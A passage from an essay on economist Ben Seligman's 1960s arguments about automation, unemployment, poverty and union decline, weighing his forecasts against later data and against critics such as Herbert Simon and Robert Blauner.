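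Two years later he published "The Impact of Positivism on Economic Thought" in *History of Political Economy*. Positivists hold that a statement counts as knowledge only if it is true by logic or can be tested by observation. Economists influenced by them, Friedman above all, tried to keep questions of fact apart from questions of value. Seligman objected to leaving values out. In *Philosophic perceptions in economic thought* (1971), published after his death, he wrote that as an economist he needed to know people's motivations, social organization, the rules of production and, in words that Stabile quotes, "above all where we want to head".

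Data cannot settle that last item, and a positivist would leave it to voters and politicians. The positivist has a point, because findings are harder for others to check when an economist mixes them with aims. Seligman's view is more convincing when the choice of what to measure already depends on an aim. For instance, economists who measure automation only by output per worker leave out what the work is like.

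### Poverty, dissent and business

Seligman's books on poverty appeared during President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, which began in 1964. He edited two collections, *Poverty as a Public Issue* (1965) and *Aspects of Poverty* (1969), and wrote *Permanent Poverty: An American Syndrome* (1968). The word "permanent" contrasted with the optimism of the time but was consistent with the doubts about faster growth that he had expressed to the Senate in 1964.

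*Economics of Dissent* (1968) collects essays and reviews from more than two decades, including the portrait of David Gordin, "Needle Trades Unionism" and "New views on labor". In it he praised Veblen's thinking as "practical and provisional", always open to change when new facts came in. He also disagreed with people on his own side. Galbraith had argued that big unions act as a "countervailing power" that checks big business. When B. J. Widick made a similar claim in *Labor Today*, Seligman replied that union leaders did not become partners in government by having coffee in the White House now and then. He pointed out that employers still encouraged workers to vote their unions out whenever they could get away with it.

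His last book, *The Potentates*, is a history of American business from the colonial merchants to the conglomerates of the 1960s. Edward Chase found it shrewd and engaging in his December 1970 review, *Tycoons to Technologists*. Seligman argued that the Constitution had "set the conditions for a businessman's civilization" by protecting property, including slaves. He also showed that businessmen who preached self-reliance were quick to ask for government help, and cited the tax breaks they got from Treasury Secretary Andrew Mellon in the 1920s. Seligman despised Henry Ford and wrote that Ford had accepted the Iron Cross from Hitler in 1938. The medal was in fact the Grand Cross of the German Eagle, a decoration for foreigners.

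The book ends with what Seligman called the "contract state", in which private firms depend on federal money for weapons and space. He asked whether a company that did 90 percent of its business with the government was really private. This argument followed from his point to the Senate that the government had paid for most of the country's research. Chase thought the closing pages hasty and uninspired.

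Chase's larger criticism was that Seligman had neglected science and technology. In Chase's view, Seligman barely suggested how much they had changed the products, communications and financing of business, and gave little attention to the scientists and engineers gaining influence within it. The gap is strange, because Seligman had published a book on automation four years earlier. He may have felt he had already covered the subject there. Chase also wanted an account of the young people who were turning against business, but part of his evidence for that trend was the success of Charles Reich's *The Greening of America*, which came out only in the fall of 1970, when Seligman's book was already in production.

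## Why did he think automation would harm workers, and was he right?

Seligman set out his case on jobs in "Automation and the State", which Commentary published in June 1964. He used the same figures in his statement to the Senate. If hours stayed the same and nobody retired, 1.5 million young entrants would enlarge a private labor force of 60 million by 2.5 percent a year, while each worker produced 3.6 percent more. Output would therefore have to grow by about 6.2 percent (1.036 × 1.025) to give everyone a job. If it grew by only 4 percent, unemployment would rise by about 1.3 million.

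Unemployment fell from an average of 5.2 percent in 1964 to 3.5 percent in 1969, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Commerce Department's current estimates put economic growth over those years at a little under 5 percent a year after inflation. Seligman's calculation implied that unemployment would rise with growth at that rate.

The explanation is in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the report of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress, which Seligman had urged Congress to create. Because people retire, the commission expected the labor force to grow by 1.9 percent a year, not 2.5 percent. It expected output per hour to rise by about 2.8 percent a year across the whole economy, including government. Seligman had relied on the years just after a recession, when output per worker usually rises quickly. Allowing for a slow fall in working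 hours, the commission concluded that output had to grow by more than 4 percent a year to keep unemployment from rising. That was still a hard target, because the economy had seldom grown faster than 3.5 percent a year for long.

The commission blamed the high unemployment of the late 1950s on weak demand. Output had grown by only 2.4 percent a year between 1953 and 1960, and another 0.4 percentage points a year would have kept unemployment from rising. "Technology eliminates jobs, not work," the members wrote. Their best evidence was that unemployment had fallen once the government cut taxes and spent more. The Vietnam War later helped lower unemployment by raising military spending and taking young men out of the civilian labor force, but the rate was already down to 4.1 percent at the end of 1965, before the war reached its full scale.

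Seligman sometimes drew much gloomier conclusions than his figures justified. In "Automation and the Unions", a 1965 *Dissent* article whose opening the blog Harry's Place reprinted in *From the Vaults*, he cited a Labor Department estimate that computers would eliminate 200,000 manufacturing jobs a year. He then cited private estimates of two million a year and calculated that at this rate the work force "would be completely abolished by 1999". That would happen only if nobody created a new job for 34 years. He probably didn't mean the date seriously, but he followed it with "A vision of empty idleness haunts us all."

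### Tax cuts, retraining and a guaranteed income

Supporters of the 1964 tax cut hoped it would add $30 billion to demand. In Commentary, Seligman replied that companies would not produce more without a market, and that there was no market "when there are no jobs". Unemployment and weak demand do reinforce each other, but a tax cut is one way to break that cycle, because it gives people money to spend before anyone hires them.

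His better objection, which he had also made to the Senate, was that more demand would not help workers whose skills nobody wanted. He wrote that using a tax cut against this kind of unemployment was like trying to "light a match to Antarctica". Carmakers, steel mills and clothing factories were mature industries, and he doubted that they could sell enough to rehire the people they had replaced.

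More unemployed people with few skills found work than he expected, since unemployment could hardly have fallen to 3.5 percent without employers hiring many of them. But the commission's own figures support part of his point. An average of 3.9 million people were unemployed in 1964, yet 14.1 million were out of work at some time during the year, and between a third and a half of them had lost their jobs permanently or indefinitely. Employment in coal mining had fallen by 46 percent between 1947 and 1954, and a low national unemployment rate did little for older miners in towns where the mine had closed.

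Seligman wanted such workers to have retraining, but he thought the existing program was far too small. Officials boasted that 88 percent of those who finished a course found jobs. He pointed out that 65,000 people had enrolled in 1963, 27,500 had received training, and only 17,000 had used it. Some of the 65,000 may still have been in class at the end of the year, so these numbers probably overstate the dropout rate. His criticism of the 88 percent figure still holds, because administrators chose applicants who were likely to succeed. People over 45 made up more than a quarter of the unemployed, but only 10 percent of the training programs involved them.

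His own remedies began with public works. Building schools, housing, parks and urban transport would employ several million people and teach them basic skills. He admired Sweden, which paid unemployed workers to move to places with jobs and had an unemployment rate of 1.5 percent. He also wanted more warning of layoffs, after the carmaker Studebaker gave 7,000 workers in South Bend, Indiana, one week's notice. He thought at least a million people would probably never work again, and asked why not "simply give them enough money" to live decently.

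*The Triple Revolution*, which he had signed that March, went further. According to *Dissent*'s notice of the Ad Hoc Committee's statement, W. H. Ferry, Gerard Piel and Robert Theobald had prepared it. Seligman's signature shows that he broadly agreed with it, but not that he wrote any of it. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", a 1960s word for computer-controlled automation. The committee argued that cybernation was breaking "the traditional link between jobs and incomes". In its view, machines could soon make almost unlimited goods with little human labor, but people without jobs could not buy them. The signers therefore wanted every individual and family to have an adequate income "as a matter of right", whether or not they worked.

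This was a much larger promise than help for a million people who could not find work. The signers proposed more modest measures for the transition. They asked for $2 billion or more a year for public works, and estimated that each $1 billion would create 150,000 to 200,000 jobs. By that estimate, $2 billion would have employed at most 400,000 people, a tenth of the official number of unemployed.

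The link between jobs and incomes did not break in the 1960s. *The Cybernation Revolution*, from the newsletter Free Systems, uses the statement as a cautionary tale about academics who obsess over the wrong problem. That is a fair criticism of the forecast, but it is a little unfair to the proposals, some of which also appealed to people who rejected the forecast. The 1966 commission dismissed the idea that a glut of productivity was about to make paid work obsolete, yet it recommended an income floor for families, permanent help with moving, and public jobs for people nobody else would hire.

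Seligman also came to support a guaranteed income. According to Stabile, he judged it the best of the government plans in *Most Notorious Victory* (1966), and gave Milton Friedman's negative income tax as an example. Under such a tax, the government might guarantee a family $3,000 a year and reduce the payment by 50 cents for every dollar the family earns. A family with no earnings would get $3,000. One that earns $2,000 would get $2,000 from the government and have $4,000 in all, so it would still be better off working.

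The commission's union members shared Seligman's sense of urgency more than his analysis. In a joint comment, Walter Reuther, president of the Auto Workers, and two other union leaders regretted that the report lacked a "tone of urgency". But they called its analysis sound on the whole, and agreed that the economy could solve the problems of the next decade if politicians were willing.

### Herbert Simon's reply

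Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, according to The American Interest's *Lessons from the First Automation Crisis* (2020). But he argued in *The Shape of Automation* that this need not cause mass unemployment.

Seligman was not persuaded, and Simon answered him in *The Automation Bogy*, published in *Dissent*. Simon named Seligman as the latest of the "criers of alarm", after Robert Heilbroner and others. He argued that liberals had a long list of things to do, and that worrying about an imaginary monster would distract them from the important ones.

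Simon gave his reasons more fully in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966, replying to Heilbroner. He agreed that machines had displaced workers from farms and factories. But he argued that those workers had not, on balance, left the labor market, because unemployment was below 4 percent after half a century of technical progress at nearly the same pace. Heilbroner feared that people would run out of things to buy. Simon didn't expect that to happen to families with incomes of $14,000 a year, his projected average for 1986, and thought the world's real economic problem was scarcity.

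Simon also wrote in his letter that "economic institutions, not technology" determine how many people have jobs. Seligman, as an institutionalist, could have accepted this. He had argued for years that the country lacked the institutions to help workers move or retrain, or to support those who could do neither. But he tended to write as if technology alone determined the number of jobs, and Simon was right about total employment.

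Simon's "on balance" leaves out what happened to the people who lost their jobs. In *Automation Anxiety*, Akst (2013) counted Seligman among the pessimists who wrongly predicted mass unemployment, but thought automation had disproportionately harmed less-skilled workers. Akst cited the economists Michael Greenstone and Adam Looney, who found that the median earnings of men aged 25 to 64 fell by 28 percent after inflation between 1969 and 2009, and by 66 percent for those without a high school diploma.

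These figures make Seligman's worry about unskilled workers look much more reasonable, although they exaggerate the effect of machines. The economy was in a deep recession in 2009, and men without diplomas were a smaller and more disadvantaged group by then than in 1969. Akst also mentioned trade and the arrival of more women and immigrants in the labor force. Automation was one of several causes, and we can't tell from his figures how much it contributed.

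Stores provide a narrower test, because Seligman predicted the automated checkout in his 1960 report for the Retail Clerks. Supermarkets began scanning barcodes in 1974, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics still counted about 3.3 million cashiers in 2023. Scanners made cashiers faster, but someone still had to scan the goods until stores got customers to do it. The bureau now expects the number of cashiers to fall by about a tenth over a decade. Seligman foresaw the technology very well but badly misjudged how soon it would threaten cashiers' jobs.

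### What happened to the work that remained

In *Most Notorious Victory*, Seligman argued that automation would harm even workers who kept their jobs. He began with a long history of technology in which, as Stabile recounts it, businessmen had tried since the start of capitalism to replace craftsmen's skills with machines, and the automatic factory was the culmination of that effort. A machine tool that followed coded instructions could do a machinist's job without him, and do it better. Computers could also combine separate operations into one continuous process. Seligman granted that this saved money and improved quality. But he thought engineers forgot the people involved: if they could make a bolt "without hands, that is feat enough".

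Seligman expected many displaced factory workers to end up in worse-paid service jobs. He criticized economists who treated workers as goods to be shipped wherever the price was highest. He thought people resisted moving for good reasons, because they had homes, skills and friends.

Workers who kept their jobs and worked with the machines would, he thought, face "an intensification of the sense of alienation". Their work would lose its spontaneity and become a set of automatic reactions. He cited one study in which workers in automated offices were more ill-tempered and prone to illness, and another in which relations in such offices had begun to resemble those on a factory floor.

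The sociologist Robert Blauner had reached the opposite conclusion in *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), a comparison of printers, textile workers, car assemblers and chemical operators. Printers, who were still craftsmen, were the least alienated and car assemblers the most. In automated chemical plants alienation was low again, because operators could move around, check instruments at their own pace and take responsibility for a whole process.

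Seligman's office studies do not refute this. The effect of automation depends on what the worker did before. A clerk who used to handle a customer's whole account and now punches cards all day has lost something, but an assembler who used to tighten the same bolts every minute may gain a good deal from a job in a control room. Seligman usually compared automated work with that of a craftsman who shaped his own materials, though relatively few factory workers in the 1950s had jobs like that. Some union leaders also disagreed with him. The American Interest reports that Reuther and others saw automation as "more blessing than curse", partly because it could get rid of the dirtiest and most tedious jobs.

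Blauner's evidence also has a weakness, because he compared different people in different industries. Chemical companies may have paid better or chosen their workers more carefully. A stronger test would follow the same workers before and after their plant automated. Without such a test, Seligman's claim is plausible for some jobs, but he stated it far too generally. Daniel Bell of the 1966 commission was more careful. Akst quotes his prediction that "mental tension" and "interminable watching" would replace muscular fatigue, which allows for both a gain and a loss to workers.

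Seligman did leave some room for hope. In a review of a book by Michael Harrington for *Partisan Review*, he described a new breed of engineers, computer experts and executives who wanted to control other people in the name of efficiency (Seligman, 1966). They needed people to be reliable, he wrote, but people are "notoriously unreliable. Perhaps that is man's salvation".

### Strikes, runaway plants and insiders

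Seligman thought automation would weaken the unions that might have protected workers from it. His clearest example was a strike by the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers against a Gulf refinery. A strike works because it stops production, but the refinery was so automated that supervisors could run it themselves. The union won only a promise of 60 days' notice before layoffs.

A refinery is an extreme case, because a few people at control panels can keep oil moving through pipes. Supervisors could not have built cars that way, and when the Auto Workers struck General Motors in September 1970, shortly before Seligman's death, they shut down most of its U.S. production. New machinery could even make a strike more bitter. Akst describes a 114-day printers' strike against New York's newspapers in 1962–63, which began partly over computerized typesetting. The printers could stop the presses, but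 the strike hastened the closing of four of the city's seven papers.

New technology also helped companies move. In the 1950s the large meatpackers closed their big city plants and opened smaller ones in smaller cities, where they could avoid unions and pay less. If a machine does the skilled part of the work, a company no longer needs to be near skilled butchers. Stabile sees the same process in the later movement of factories abroad. Seligman had identified something important, but companies also needed good roads to get their meat to market and state laws that made it hard to unionize a new plant.

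Seligman was especially critical of how unions used their power. John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers had let the coal companies mechanize because he preferred half a million miners on good wages to a million in poverty. Seligman remarked that Lewis won a reputation as a "labor statesman" while several hundred thousand miners lost their jobs. In Lewis's defense, coal was losing customers to oil and gas and would have lost them faster at higher prices, though this didn't help the miners who had to leave.

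The longshoremen's union on the Pacific docks divided workers into two groups. The "A" men were on a register that gave them regular work and benefits, while employers called in the "B" men only when they needed extra hands. When machines reduced the work, the "B" men lost it. Most of them were Black, and the work they did get was usually the worst on the docks. James Boggs, a Black auto worker in Detroit who had also signed *The Triple Revolution*, was concerned with the same issue. The University of Minnesota Press podcast *Cybercultural revolution in the 1960s*, about Brian Bartell's book on Black Power and capitalism, lists both the statement and Boggs's 1964 speech "The Negro and Cybernation" among its references.

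These cases supported what Seligman had told the Senate, that bargaining helps only workers who still have jobs. This is his strongest argument about unions, because it doesn't depend on forecasting how fast machines will spread. Employers bargain with people who can stop the work, and someone who lost a job two years ago can't do that and may no longer vote in the union. *The Triple Revolution* urged unions to bargain for the displaced and to organize the unemployed, but it did not explain what the unemployed could withhold from an employer.

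### Union decline

Seligman asked whether unions faced a future "of declining power and influence", and they did. About a third of American employees belonged to unions in the mid-1950s, and the share had already begun to fall when he wrote. By 2024 it was 9.9 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Stabile is right to give him credit for this, since many economists of the time thought unions were still gaining power.

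But a correct forecast of decline does not prove that automation caused it. Stabile argues that automation facilitated the other causes, including manufacturing's shrinking share of the economy and the movement of plants to places without unions. That is reasonable for meatpacking and some other factory work, but it fits the public sector badly. Government offices bought computers too, yet 32 percent of public employees belonged to unions in 2024, compared with 6 percent in private industry. Public unions grew rapidly from the 1960s, after many governments began to allow their employees to bargain. Seligman had expected white-collar workers to be difficult to organize. He was right about private offices, but teachers and clerks in government joined unions in large numbers.

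Canada is another difficulty for an explanation based mainly on machines. Its employers have had access to much the same technology, yet close to 30 percent of its employees are still in unions. Canadian labor law generally makes it easier to form a union and harder for an employer to fight one. Seligman's reply to Widick shows that he knew employers' resistance mattered.
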